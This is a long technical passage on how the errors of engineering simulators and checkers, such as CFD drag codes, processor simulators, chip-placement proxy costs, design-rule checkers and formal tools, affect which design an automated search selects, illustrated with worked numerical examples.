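NASA (2026) warns in a handbook on applying its standard that engineers who skip this step and go straight to measurements may wrongly conclude that a simulator is valid. For example, a program error might raise a bracket's calculated strength by 10% while a wrong material value lowers it by about as much. The simulator would match a load test on that bracket but give a wrong answer when someone entered a correct value for another metal.

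Next, engineers estimate the discretisation error. Suppose a simulator calculates a body's drag coefficient on three meshes, each twice as fine as the last, and gives 0.0360, 0.0312 and 0.0300. On sufficiently fine meshes, the error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where h is the mesh spacing and p is the order of convergence. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, estimates p from the changes between meshes:

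p = ln[(0.0360 − 0.0312) / (0.0312 − 0.0300)] / ln 2 = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

Each change is a quarter of the one before. If the pattern continued, further refinement would lower the drag by 0.0003, then by 0.000075, and so on, for a total of 0.0004. Richardson extrapolation calculates the end point directly:

0.0300 − (0.0312 − 0.0300) / (2² − 1) = 0.0296.

Engineers usually report an error band as well. Roache proposed the grid convergence index for this purpose in *Perspective*. It takes the estimated error as a fraction of the finest result and multiplies it by a safety factor, which is 1.25 when three or more meshes are available and 3 when there are only two:

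1.25 × (0.0012 / 0.0300) / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

These estimates rely on Richardson extrapolation, which is accurate only when the meshes are fine enough (Phillips and Roy, 2014). The NPARC Alliance tests this by also calculating the index for the two coarser meshes and checking that it is about 2ᵖ times the index for the two finer ones. Here the coarser index is 6.4%, and the ratio is 3.8, compared with an expected 4. But when p is calculated from the same three results, the ratio is necessarily near 2ᵖ whenever the two finest results are close together. A fourth mesh is a stronger test, and it should give a drag of about 0.0297.

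According to Lockard (2010), refining a three-dimensional problem in both space and time by a factor r multiplies the work by r⁴. Halving the mesh spacing and time step therefore takes 16 times the work, and halving them twice to get a third mesh takes 256 times the work of the coarsest. Lockard adds that most fluid simulations already use meshes near the limit of what their users can run. For studies that need tens or hundreds of runs, the NPARC Alliance accepts a coarser mesh if engineers estimate its larger error.

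The 1.7% figure also applies to only one shape and one quantity. If a search later adds a small bump to the body, the same mesh may be too coarse to capture the flow around the bump.

### Comparing the result with measurements

A finer mesh brings the result closer to the exact solution of the chosen equations, but those equations may still describe the real flow badly, and only measurements can show this. Besides the checks above, ASME says that a comparison of simulation with experiment must account for the effect of uncertain inputs and the uncertainty of the experiment, and must measure how far the two results differ.

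Suppose a wind tunnel gives a drag of 0.0320 for the same body. The measurement is uncertain by ±0.0006, inputs such as air speed contribute ±0.0005, and the mesh contributes another ±0.0005. If these are independent, they combine to

√(0.0006² + 0.0005² + 0.0005²) ≈ 0.0009.

The simulated drag of 0.0300 is 0.0020 too low, which is more than these uncertainties can explain. The engineer can conclude that the equations or the assumptions behind them understate the drag by roughly 0.0011 to 0.0029, even though the mesh study went well.

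A less precise experiment would make it harder to detect the simulator's error. If the tunnel's uncertainty were ±0.0025, the combined uncertainty would be about 0.0026, and the same difference of 0.0020 would no longer be evidence against the simulator. Agreement therefore means little unless the engineer limits how uncertain the comparison may be. NASA recommends setting both the acceptance criteria and the allowed uncertainties before testing, so that pressure on resources does not influence what counts as a pass. Engineers who tune a simulator to measurements should hold back some of the data to check the tuned version.

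One successful comparison with the real system establishes only what NASA calls "point validation". To establish a range, engineers vary the inputs, repeat the comparison and record where the results agree. NASA's handbook gives the example of a simulator that predicts the power from the International Space Station's solar arrays as parts of the station cast shadows on them. The simulator uses a simplified model of the station and largely ignores light reflected from nearby hardware, but it matched video stills and telemetry from orbit well, and NASA gives it the top score for validation. Engineers could take measurements across the station's operating conditions because the station existed and those conditions were known. A design search changes the shape itself, and most of the shapes have not been built, so engineers cannot measure them to check the simulator.

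### The error away from the data

Since nobody can measure every candidate, engineers must estimate the simulator's error for the rest. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, treated that error as an unknown function. In their formula, a measurement z of design d is

z(d) = ρ η(d, θ) + δ(d) + ε.

Here η is the simulator's output, θ stands for parameters that engineers tune, such as a material's stiffness, ρ is a scale factor, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ(d) is the true value minus the scaled output, and it depends on the design. If ρ is 1, δ(d) is the error b(d) from the earlier sections with its sign reversed.

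Tuning cannot entirely remove the discrepancy δ because, as *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) explains, no values of θ make an inexact model match the physical system for every input. To estimate δ between measurements, Kennedy and O'Hagan assumed that it follows a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar designs tend to have similar errors. The further a design is from the measured ones, the less we can learn about its error from the measurements.

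For example, an engineer tests a bracket with a 4 mm rib. The simulator predicts that it will carry 1,000 N, but it carries 920 N, so δ is −80 N. Before the test, the engineer expected no error on average, with a standard deviation of 100 N, and assumed a correlation of exp(−t²/2) between the errors for two ribs whose thicknesses differ by t mm. After the test, the estimated discrepancy for a 3.5 mm rib is −71 N, with a standard deviation of 47 N. For a 1.5 mm rib, it is −4 N, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 100 N, so the engineer has learned practically nothing about the simulator's error at that thickness.

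The correction lowers the score of ribs near the tested one but almost disappears for a 1.5 mm rib, so a search that uses only the corrected score may favour designs that nobody has tested. The engineer could see this risk from the standard deviation, but only if the search takes it into account.

Even the standard deviation can mislead, because it describes unseen errors only if they resemble the known ones, and errors from buckling may not. A slender rib's buckling stress is proportional to the square of its thickness, while the metal's yield stress stays the same. If a 4 mm rib would buckle at four times the yield stress, a 2 mm rib would buckle just as it yields, and a 1.5 mm rib would buckle at 56% of the yield stress. A simulator that omits buckling could agree with load tests down to 2 mm. But if it predicted 1,000 N for a bracket with a 1.5 mm rib, the bracket would fail at about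 560 N, more than four of the stated standard deviations below the prediction.

The measurements may not show why the simulator is wrong either. The missing 80 N could mean that the metal is weaker than its data sheet value, which would change θ, or that the simulator omits some physics, which belongs in δ. Both explanations fit the 4 mm test but lead to different predictions for other ribs. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) reports that the method predicts physical behaviour more dependably than it identifies the parameters. That helps engineers who work close to the data, but extrapolation requires the right explanation.

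### Why a search tends to leave the range

An engineer who modifies last year's bracket usually stays close to designs that someone has already built and tested, but an automated search doesn't tend to. When it minimises weight, it removes material until it reaches some limit, and if the simulator overstates the strength of thin ribs, it removes more than it should.

The validated range can also be a very small part of the space a search explores. Suppose tests have covered the middle 80% of the allowed values of every design parameter, in all combinations. With 10 parameters, the tested region contains 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible designs. With 40, the number in Drela's airfoil optimisation, it contains about 0.01%. Real tests cover far fewer combinations.

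When a search leaves the stated range, it may reach designs affected by physics that the simulator's users had good reason to ignore. ESRD, which sells simulation software, recommends the simplest model that includes every phenomenon with a significant effect on the quantity of interest. For thick ribs, that model can leave out buckling. Once the search makes the ribs thin, the simulator is unchanged, but leaving out buckling is now a modelling error.

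NASA uses the following scale to rate how well a proposed use fits a simulator. A use must meet both conditions to reach a level.

| Level | Where the proposed use lies | Difference from earlier uses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Inside the range of successful comparisons with measurements or other reference data | Almost none |
| 3 | Inside the range where engineers have checked the numerical solution | Minor |
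| 2 | Inside the limits within which the simulator functions | Moderate |
| 1 | The simulator's type, field and purpose fit the use | Substantial, or no earlier use |
| 0 | Too little evidence to judge | Too little evidence to judge |

If each candidate in a search counts as a proposed use, a slightly lighter version of a tested bracket might reach level 4, while an unfamiliar lattice might reach only level 1 or 2. An ordinary search would score both in the same units and rank them together. NASA requires engineers who use a simulator outside its range to attach a warning stating which limit was exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect on the results. A search would need a similar label on each score to treat the lattice's result with more caution.

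NASA requires engineers to determine and report these levels but sets no minimum, so meeting the standard does not guarantee an accurate result. A team could report level 1 for the lattice, build it anyway and still comply.

Validation also assumes that each run represents the intended problem, which is harder to ensure when software prepares the runs. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, had language models help set up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. Current documentation and worked examples raised the number of structurally valid inputs from 5 of 20 to all 20. All 20 runs met the full acceptance criteria only when deterministic code prepared the complete input. Some simulations in their supporting tests passed the physics checks but did not match the problem description. During development, regenerating an input file to clear some warnings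 also removed the event that drove the solver, and the simulator stopped without calculating any time steps.

### Novelty and new measurements

Confining a search to the validated range would defeat much of the purpose of searching. If every acceptable bracket must resemble a tested one, the search can only refine known shapes, not discover a better kind of bracket. This objection is especially strong in fields such as processor design, where some researchers want search to find structures that people have overlooked.

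NASA permits extrapolation to such designs within the limits where the simulator functions, provided that the results carry the warning. In its handbook, NASA accepts that exploration and research often require extrapolation, and urges engineers to widen the range with new tests at every opportunity. If later measurements confirm a prediction outside the simulator's range, engineers can extend the range to include it. A search could therefore alternate with testing. It would propose a design somewhat beyond the range, and engineers would build and measure it, then use the result to correct the simulator or extend its range before the search continued. They could also limit how far the search may move between tests.

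In the bracket example, the choice of which rib to test determines whether the engineer finds the error. A load test on a 2 mm rib would cut the stated uncertainty for a 1.5 mm rib from 100 N to about 46 N. But the 2 mm rib would show no sign of buckling, so the engineer would become more confident in a prediction that is wrong by about 440 N. A test on the 1.5 mm rib would expose the error.

Testing the winning design is thus the most direct safeguard for the part someone intends to build. It cannot recover sound designs that the simulator rejected, and if the winner fails, the search may have mostly explored the wrong region. How often engineers can afford to test depends on the product, since a small bracket is cheap to make and break but an aircraft structure is expensive. ASME's *Vvuq 90 Credibility Assurance Framework for Aircraft Structures* reports that the development and certification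 of aircraft structures still rely heavily on extensive physical testing.

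## How large simulator errors are, and when they change which design wins

All three views accept that every engineering simulator has some error, but they disagree about whether the error changes which design wins. Defenders of engineering tools argue that a search only compares candidates, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change the result. Whether they are right depends on how much the error varies between designs, which engineers measure less often than its average size.

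### When an error cancels

Suppose two designs have true scores of 100 and 104, where higher is better. If a simulator overestimates both scores by 10, it gives 110 and 114, and the better design still wins. If another simulator overestimates the first score by 10 and the second by 2, it gives 110 and 106, and the worse design wins, even though the average error is 6 instead of 10.

With y for the true score and b for the error, as before, design 1 wrongly beats design 2 when

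b₁ − b₂ > y₂ − y₁.

Here the errors differ by 8, but the true scores differ by only 4. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace this reasoning to a 2015 analysis by Song and colleagues of how to select the best of several simulated alternatives. Their paper, *SIRIS*, tests whether language models can judge errors like these.

An error that multiplies every positive score by the same factor also doesn't change their order. If the simulator overstates scores of 100 and 104 by 10%, it reports 110 and 114.4.

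An error shared by all designs does not cancel when the verifier compares a design with a fixed limit. If a bracket must carry 1,000 N and the simulator overstates every bracket's strength by 100 N, it ranks the brackets correctly but passes one that fails at 950 N. Most searches use limits as well as rankings, so they also need some absolute accuracy.

The same omission can be harmless in one comparison and decisive in another. Hwang and colleagues describe simulators of large computer clusters that ignore competition for shared network bandwidth. This lets them model thousands of processors, but they may underestimate how long data takes to move. Suppose such a simulator compares two ways of dividing up a job:

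| | Computing | Data transfer without competition | Simulated total | Total if competition triples transfer time | Total if it adds 20% to transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 90 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms | 120 ms | 102 ms |
| Design B | 70 ms | 20 ms | 90 ms | 130 ms | 94 ms |

Design B is faster in the simulator, which ignores competition for the network. It is also the right choice on a lightly loaded network, even though both simulated totals are wrong. On a busy network design A is faster, because design B moves twice as much data and the simulator therefore underestimates its time by more. To judge whether the simulator picked the right design, an engineer who knows about this omission also needs to know how much data each design moves and how busy the network is.

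### Aircraft drag, before and after the flow separates

Aerodynamics has some of the best public evidence on simulator error. Since 2001 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has held workshops at which teams use their own codes to calculate the forces on the same aircraft shape. Most of the codes solve the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which describe the average flow, with a simplified model to approximate the effect of turbulence.

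Results were poor at the first AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop. *Summary of Data from the Sixth AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop*, by Tinoco, Brodersen and colleagues, reports that 18 participants used 14 codes and that their drag predictions for a single condition spread over 270 drag counts. A drag count is 0.0001 of the drag coefficient. By the fourth workshop, in 2009, the spread had fallen to 41 counts, excluding one outlier. Part of the improvement may come from a change of test shape between the two workshops. Tinoco and colleagues still considered the predictions less dependable than wind-tunnel tests.

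The codes agreed more closely at the second workshop, in 2003, than in 2001, but *Statistical Analysis of the AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop CFD Solutions* reports that refining the mesh did not significantly improve their agreement further. The aircraft at that workshop had pockets of separated flow, where the air no longer follows the surface, and the organisers suspected that these pockets kept finer meshes from helping.

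Later workshops used the Common Research Model, a shape that represents a modern airliner. *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* summarises the 33 sets of results that 18 teams submitted for the seventh workshop in June 2022. At a lift coefficient of 0.58, with the flow still mostly attached to the wing, Tinoco and Keye, who wrote the summary, saw no clear difference between types of mesh or turbulence model.

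As the nose of the aircraft rises, the shock wave on top of the wing strengthens and the air behind it separates. At an angle of 4.25 degrees, the codes' lift coefficients differed by up to 0.05 and their pitching-moment coefficients by up to 0.043. The pitching moment is the aircraft's tendency to turn its nose up or down. Tinoco and Keye point out that predicting how it changes at high angles matters for safety.

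The workshop results contain both kinds of error. The codes calculated too much lift near the rear edge of the outer wing, and this excess changed little as the angle of attack increased, so it mostly shifted each curve as a whole. The codes also placed the shock wave at different points, which spread the curves apart. To remove the constant part of the error, Tinoco and Keye shifted each code's curve to pass through the measured values at a lift coefficient of 0.53, where the flow is attached. The curves were then essentially identical up to a coefficient of about 0.57, above which separation increases. AIAA's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 Workshop Update* (2024) reports consistent results up to a somewhat higher coefficient, about 0.61, and a significant spread beyond it.

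Tinoco and Keye conclude that both simulation codes and wind tunnels predict differences better than absolute values. This supports the defenders of engineering tools, because a search depends on differences between designs. The best test of this conclusion was at the sixth workshop, in 2016, which varied the aircraft's shape as well as its angle. Teams calculated the drag added by the engine housings and the pylons that hold them, and Tinoco and colleagues rated the predictions of this difference very good.

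Support for calculated increments weakens when the flow separates. *Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* (2024), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), considers them acceptable near the cruise condition and for attached flow in general, but reports significant challenges elsewhere. At the sixth workshop, only five solutions matched the test data beyond the angle of attack at which the pitching moment changes its trend, according to AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII (DPW-7)* (2024). Many of the others showed the flow separating too early. A search that used one of those codes to reject wings with early separation would also reject some sound wings.

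When an optimiser compares two similar wings at cruise, the difference in drag is therefore more reliable than either drag figure. If the air separates from one wing but stays attached to the other, the simulator's errors on the two may be largely unrelated. Much of an aircraft designer's work involves separated flow. Tinoco and colleagues estimate that refining the shape for high-speed flight usually takes less than a quarter of the aerodynamic effort on an airliner, and much of the rest concerns loads and handling near the limits of flight, where large regions of flow separate.

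A search normally uses one code for every candidate, so the spread between codes does not measure the error in a search. But if two codes disagree about which wing is better, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because codes can share an error, as they did with the excess lift near the rear edge. The workshops also used a shape that engineers knew well. Tinoco and Keye attribute the good results from standard meshes to decades of work on guidelines for such simple shapes. They expect meshes that adapt to the solution to help most where there is little earlier experience. An unfamiliar wing from an automated search would be such a case.

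Even a single code can give more than one answer to the same problem. Wegener (2026), of DLR, found two solutions for an aircraft at an angle of 25 degrees on the same mesh with the same settings, both converged to very high precision. On a finer mesh, he again found more than one solution when he raised the angle from 26 to 27 degrees and then returned to 26. If a search starts each calculation from the previous candidate's flow, two identical wings could receive different scores because of what the search tested before them.

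Surrogates can inherit these errors. *ONERA's CRM WBPN database for machine learning activities* (2025) describes a database of RANS simulations of the Common Research Model, built by the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to support machine learning. It acknowledges that the simulations have inherently limited validity for separated flow, so a surrogate that reproduced them perfectly could still be wrong about when a wing loses lift.

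AIAA set up a working group to find the source of the spread at the seventh workshop. The eighth workshop was scheduled for 6–7 June 2026, with its key findings to be presented in 2027, according to *AePW-4 High-Angle Working Group Meeting* (Chwalowski, 2026).

### Errors that vary with the program

Processor simulators pose a different problem because a processor's speed depends on the program it runs. In *Sources of Error in Full-System Simulation* (2014), Gutierrez and colleagues adjusted gem5, one of the simulators in Sankaralingam's sequence of tests, to resemble an ARM development board more closely, then compared the two. On a standard set of programs, gem5's running times were off by 13% on average, or by 5% if overestimates and underestimates were allowed to cancel out.

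If a simulator's estimate is 18% too high on one program and 8% too low on another, its average error is only 5% because the two errors partly cancel, but the average size of its errors is 13%. The simulator may then overestimate or underestimate the benefit of a design that mainly speeds up the first program, relative to one that mainly speeds up the second. Other simulators have errors of similar size. One comparison of Sniper with an Intel processor found an error of 11.1%, and one of ZSim found an average error of 10%.

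These figures come from running many programs on one processor. For design search, what matters is how the error changes when the programs stay the same and the processor changes. A simulator with the same 13% error on every version of a cache would rank the versions perfectly, while one with a 3% average error could rank them wrongly if it overestimated the performance of a particular type of cache.

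*Architectural Simulators Considered Harmful*, a 2015 article by Nowatzki and colleagues, addresses this second danger. Researchers often defend a simulator by saying that it predicts relative changes well even if its absolute figures are wrong. According to Hwang and colleagues' summary, the article warns that relative trends may also be wrong when the simulator's error interacts with the technique being tested. For example, a simulator that makes each main-memory access too slow will exaggerate the benefit of any circuit that avoids such accesses. It may still compare two similar prefetchers fairly, but it would overrate both relative to a change that speeds up arithmetic.

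Walker, Bischoff and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware-Validated CPU Performance and Energy Modelling*, similarly warn that researchers often do not fully understand the errors in tools such as gem5, and that these errors may affect their conclusions. That warning leaves open how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to build several competing designs and check whether the simulator ranked them correctly, which is far more expensive than running more programs on an existing board.

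### The dispute over chip macro placement

The debate over scores that are quick to compute has been most heated in chip layout. In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the proxy gap: a quick predictor may track the real target on familiar cases but mislead designers when the workload, the type of design or the constraints change.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature in 2021 by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, describes a program that learned to place macros, the large ready-made blocks on a chip, most of them memories. Other tools must then position many small cells and route the wires between them before engineers can measure signal timing and power accurately, and this takes far too long to repeat for every candidate. The program instead learned from a proxy cost that combined estimates of wire length,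 congestion and how densely the components are packed.

The proxy cost uses wire length and crowding as stand-ins for timing and power, on the assumption that shorter wires and less crowding usually improve both. That is reasonable on average, but one long wire on the slowest path can limit the speed of a whole chip while adding very little to total wire length.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego took layouts through the later design steps and compared their proxy costs with the final results. The two correlated poorly, so a layout with a lower proxy cost did not reliably have better timing or power. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, which sells competing tools, also criticised the proxy for leaving out timing. He argued more broadly that the evidence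 did not support Google's claims for the method.

A rank correlation makes clear what is at stake for a search. Kendall's version takes every pair of layouts and subtracts the share that the proxy puts in the wrong order from the share it puts in the right order. If there are no ties and the result is τ, the proxy orders a fraction

(1 + τ) / 2

of the pairs correctly. A proxy with τ = 0.2 would be right about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It could still guide a search away from very bad layouts, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between the best two.

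In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied for Google that the San Diego researchers had not trained the program on other chips first, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too early. They also argued that the critics' data showed a weak but positive correlation between the proxy cost and most of the final measures, and that machine learning often succeeds with such proxies. Google reports that it has used the method in several generations of its AI chips.

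The objections about training mainly concern how well Google's program minimises the proxy cost. They are a weaker answer to the criticism of the proxy itself, because better training would lower proxy costs without making the proxy a better guide to timing. They are still relevant, since the correlation might be different among layouts from a fully trained program. To reply that the correlation is weak but positive is to accept much of the criticism. A weak correlation can improve the average layout over a long search, but it gives little reason to expect that the layout with the lowest proxy cost is the best one.

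Google's use of the layouts shows that at least some were good enough to manufacture, though engineers checked them with standard tools first. Their use does not show how often the best candidate scored best on the proxy. Google has not published its chip designs, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on them. At the end of 2024, the two sides still disagreed about what a fair test would be.

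### The accuracy a search needs

The amount that a simulator's errors can cost a search has a simple limit. Let w be the design that wins and o the one that is truly best. Since w won, its reported score was at least as high:

y(w) + b(w) ≥ y(o) + b(o).

Rearranging gives

y(o) − y(w) ≤ b(w) − b(o).

The loss from choosing the wrong design therefore never exceeds the difference between the simulator's errors on the two designs. In the first example, that difference was 8 units and the loss was 4.

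This explains why an average error says so little about a search. Suppose a simulator's errors typically have a size of 10 units (a standard deviation, with errors that follow a normal distribution) and the two leading designs truly differ by 4. The chance that the simulator reverses them depends on how closely its errors on the two designs correlate:

| Correlation between the errors | Chance of choosing the worse design |
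|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% |

The typical error is the same in every row. The correlation between two designs' errors is likely to be high for brackets that differ only in the width of a hole, and lower for a solid bracket and a lattice. A simulator that works very well for refining one kind of design may therefore be unreliable for comparing two kinds, and that comparison matters most when the goal of a search is to find something new.

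Simulator errors often change which of several close competitors wins, but the resulting loss is small. If the two leading designs differ by only 1 unit, even a correlation of 0.99 gives a 24% chance of choosing the worse one, but that choice loses only 1 unit. Large losses come from errors big enough to rank a poor design above much better ones, as happened with the checkerboards in topology optimisation.

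A search therefore needs a verifier that ranks its leading candidates correctly, or misranks only those that are nearly equal. Scores for weaker designs can be inaccurate as long as no error lifts one of them to the top. Results from the drag workshops suggest that good flow codes meet this requirement for similar aircraft near cruise but often fail it when the flow separates. The published average errors for processor simulators do not show whether the simulators meet it, because each average covers only one machine. The evidence is weakest for the proxy cost used in macro placement, since its critics found that it correlated poorly with the final results and its defenders claimed only a weak correlation.

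## What design-rule checkers test and what they leave untested

Google's engineers checked the disputed layouts with standard tools before manufacture. One standard tool for chips is the design-rule checker, which measures the shapes in a layout and compares them with a list of limits. It doesn't predict speed or power, so it avoids most of the errors that simulators make, but it can miss problems that the list doesn't cover.

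### From polygons to a list of violations

A chip layout is a stack of layers, each a flat drawing made of polygons. Some layers define transistors, others hold metal wires, and small connectors called vias join one wiring layer to the next. The foundry, the company that makes the chip, supplies the design rules for each of its processes. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rule2DRC* that foundries publish these rules as written descriptions and as an executable script called a rule deck.

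A width rule sets the narrowest wire allowed, and a spacing rule sets the smallest gap between two shapes. An enclosure rule requires the metal around a via to extend past it, so that the two still connect if the layers are slightly misaligned. A density rule keeps the share of metal in each region between two limits, because polishing wears sparse and crowded regions at different rates.

The checker applies every rule to every relevant shape and reports the coordinates of each violation. Many rules depend on a shape's surroundings. *AgentDRC* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that requires 27 nanometres (nm) between the corners of two vias if the metal extends past only one of them. The shortest repair is to lengthen the metal without moving either via. For the newest processes, below 2 nm, *SCALE* (Ho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts hundreds of such conditional rules among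 thousands of rules.

### Why a rule only stands in for manufacturability

Foundries derive design rules from test chips. They make wires with many different widths and gaps, measure how often each kind fails, and set a single threshold for each rule at which failures are rare enough. The checker compares each gap in a design with the threshold, but it does not predict whether that gap will fail in manufacture.

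The real risk changes gradually. *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* (2025) describes the penalty for breaking a rule as a loss of yield, meaning that some percentage of the devices may not work. A layout that obeys the rule can lose yield too. Suppose that a gap of exactly the minimum size has a one-in-a-billion chance of closing up, and that failures are independent. A chip with 10 million such gaps fails about 1% of the time. A chip with 500 million fails with probability

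1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%.

A person might use the minimum allowed gap only where space is tight, but a search that minimises area has a reason to use it everywhere. A design-rule checker reports no violations in either case.

### Patterns that obey the rules and print badly

Foundries print each layer by projecting an image of it onto the wafer, a process called lithography. The image is slightly blurred, so the printed position of an edge depends on all the shapes nearby, but a spacing rule usually tests only two shapes at a time. Some combinations of shapes therefore pass every rule and still print with a broken wire or with two wires touching. Engineers call the places where this happens lithography hotspots. According to *Creation and Fixing of Lithography Hotspots with Synopsys Tools* (2018), they can be a major cause of lost yield at the 14 and 7 nm generations, especially when the design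 rules are aggressive.

In a hypothetical example, a rule requires a gap of at least 28 nm, and two wires are drawn 30 nm apart. In open surroundings, each facing edge prints 2 nm too far out, which leaves a gap of 26 nm. In crowded surroundings, each edge prints 6 nm too far out at normal settings, which leaves 18 nm, and 13 nm too far out when the exposure is slightly too strong, which leaves 4 nm. The checker passes the wires in both places because it measures the drawn gap of 30 nm.

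Lithography simulation can show the difference because it calculates the printed shape. *Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two common measures. Edge placement error is the distance between the intended and printed edges. For the crowded wires at normal settings, it is 6 nm. The process variation band is the area over which the printed edge moves as focus and exposure vary. Between the two settings in the example, the band is 7 nm wide along each edge.

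These simulations are accurate but slow. In *Lithography Hotspot Detection and Mitigation in Nanometer VLSI*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2014) considered it almost impossible to run detailed ones inside the loop that optimises a layout, and discussed two faster methods. Pattern matching compares the layout with patterns already known to print badly (hotspots), so it can miss new ones. Machine learning predicts hotspots from examples, so it is a surrogate and tends to be less accurate on layouts unlike those examples. Both methods are therefore less reliable when a search looks for unfamiliar layouts.

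Checking each standard cell (a small ready-made circuit) separately doesn't rule out weak points when design software assembles the cells into a larger layout. *An Automated System for Checking Lithography Friendliness of Standard Cells* (2018) presents software that finds the cells that tend to create these weak points.

### Errors in the deck and waived violations

A foundry can choose the right rule and still encode it wrongly. Kim and colleagues reproduce a rule for high-voltage transistors under which certain regions must not overlap a neighbouring region called the n-well and must stay at least 0.550 micrometres away from it. Their reference script tests the spacing with one command and reports overlaps with another. Without the overlap command, the script might pass a region that lies entirely inside the n-well.

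Engineers test a deck by running it on small layouts whose correct verdicts they know. If the deck mistakenly set a minimum gap too low, at 0.540 micrometres, it would still judge test gaps of 0.500 and 0.600 correctly, but a gap of 0.545 would reveal the error. Kim and colleagues therefore include layouts that break a rule by the smallest possible margin, along with unusual arrangements.

One benchmark was built to measure how well language models write rule scripts. It has 1,000 rules and 13,921 layouts, about 14 per rule, while an earlier project, *DRC-Coder* (2024), tested 7 rules on 207 standard-cell layouts. A script counts as correct only if it agrees with the reference script on all of its rule's layouts. A script that passes may still be wrong, because 14 layouts can't cover every arrangement and the reference script could itself contain errors. For 690 of the rules, a language model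 drafted the rule, the reference script and the layouts together. People reviewed every task, but a misunderstanding they missed could appear in both the reference script and the layouts.

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to choose among several candidate scripts without a reference. Their program groups scripts that have given identical results so far, then draws new layouts intended to produce different results within a group. If two scripts give different results for the same layout, at least one is wrong. But if all the scripts contain the same mistake, comparing their results won't reveal it.

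Foundries need similar tests for the hotspot patterns in their design kits. *Creation and Fixing of Lithography Hotspots with Synopsys Tools* describes how to make layout software produce known hotspots, so that engineers can confirm before releasing the kit that the detection rules find them.

A search program may not use the full deck while it runs. *EvoDRC* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) notes that routers, the programs that draw the wires, check a simplified set of rules to save time. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a single sign-off check took between 10 seconds and 3 hours, so the time saved can be large. Liu and colleagues ran a commercial layout tool's own repair function on five designs and then applied the sign-off deck. On the largest design, a processor, violations fell from 9,395 to 2,750. The tool may have recognised some of the remaining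 violations but been unable to fix them, but a search that stopped when the tool finished would still have kept an illegal design.

Engineers can also waive a violation. Design rules are conservative and exclude some layouts that would work, so the foundry may agree that a particular exception is safe. The engineer records the waiver, and later reports omit that violation. A waiver can cause false passes if the layout around it changes or if it covers a whole region. A search that keeps editing a waived region could add a harmful violation that nobody sees. Limiting the waiver to the exact shapes the engineer reviewed avoids this.

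### Legal layouts that do the wrong thing

An empty layout passes every width and spacing rule. A width rule has the form

for every shape p on the layer, width(p) ≥ the minimum,

and a layer with no shapes contains nothing that could break it. A minimum-density rule would reject the empty layout, but a designer could satisfy that rule by filling the area with evenly spaced metal rectangles. The result would be legal to manufacture and would compute nothing. Apart from waived violations, a layout must pass the rule check before the foundry will make it, but passing is no evidence that the circuit works.

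Layout-versus-schematic comparison (LVS) tests some of what design-rule checkers leave untested. A program identifies the transistors in the layout, traces the wires between them, and compares the result with a list of the intended components and connections. An empty layout fails this comparison because it has no transistors. LVS also detects when a router has swapped two wires.

Layout-versus-schematic (LVS) checking mainly tests what connects to what, so a wire can pass even if it is far too long. A uniform wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so its delay grows with the square of the length, and tripling the length makes the delay about nine times as long. Timing analysis accounts for these effects, so it can detect the slow wire.

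| Faulty layout | Why the rule checker can pass it | Check that can expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No shapes at all | Nothing breaks a width or spacing rule | LVS |
| Two wires swapped | Both have legal widths and gaps | LVS |
| A correct connection along a very long wire | Most length is legal | Timing analysis |
| A legal gap that nearly closes in print | The checker measures the drawing | Lithography simulation |
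| A faithful drawing of a faulty circuit | The rules don't describe the circuit's purpose | Functional simulation or formal checking |

### Passing because nothing was tested

A formal tool can pass a circuit for a trivial reason, just as a rule checker can pass an empty layout. The tool tries to prove that a circuit has a stated property for every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose the property is that the circuit acknowledges every request within three clock cycles. If a design error holds the request signal at zero, no request ever arrives, so the property is true and the tool reports a proof even if the acknowledgement circuit is missing. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. An assumption about the inputs that accidentally rules out requests can also cause one.

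A rule that every request must be acknowledged passes vacuously if no request can ever occur. Formal tools can detect this with a second check that searches for a sequence of events that includes a request. If they find one, they show it to the engineer as a witness. If they prove that none exists, they mark the pass as vacuous. Another method replaces the rule's conclusion with something impossible, such as an acknowledgement signal that is on and off at once. If the proof still succeeds, it didn't depend on the original conclusion.

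Rule decks can have the same fault. Scripts refer to layers by number, so a mistyped number could make a rule check an empty layer and pass every layout. A test layout that should fail would expose the mistake, which is why Kim and colleagues give every rule both passing and failing examples.

A witness shows only that the precondition can occur. A circuit that acknowledges every request and then returns the wrong data still satisfies the property. In *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) point out that assertions and proofs can pass the tools' checks without capturing everything the designer intended. They say a useful property must have valid syntax, match the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals at the right clock cycles.

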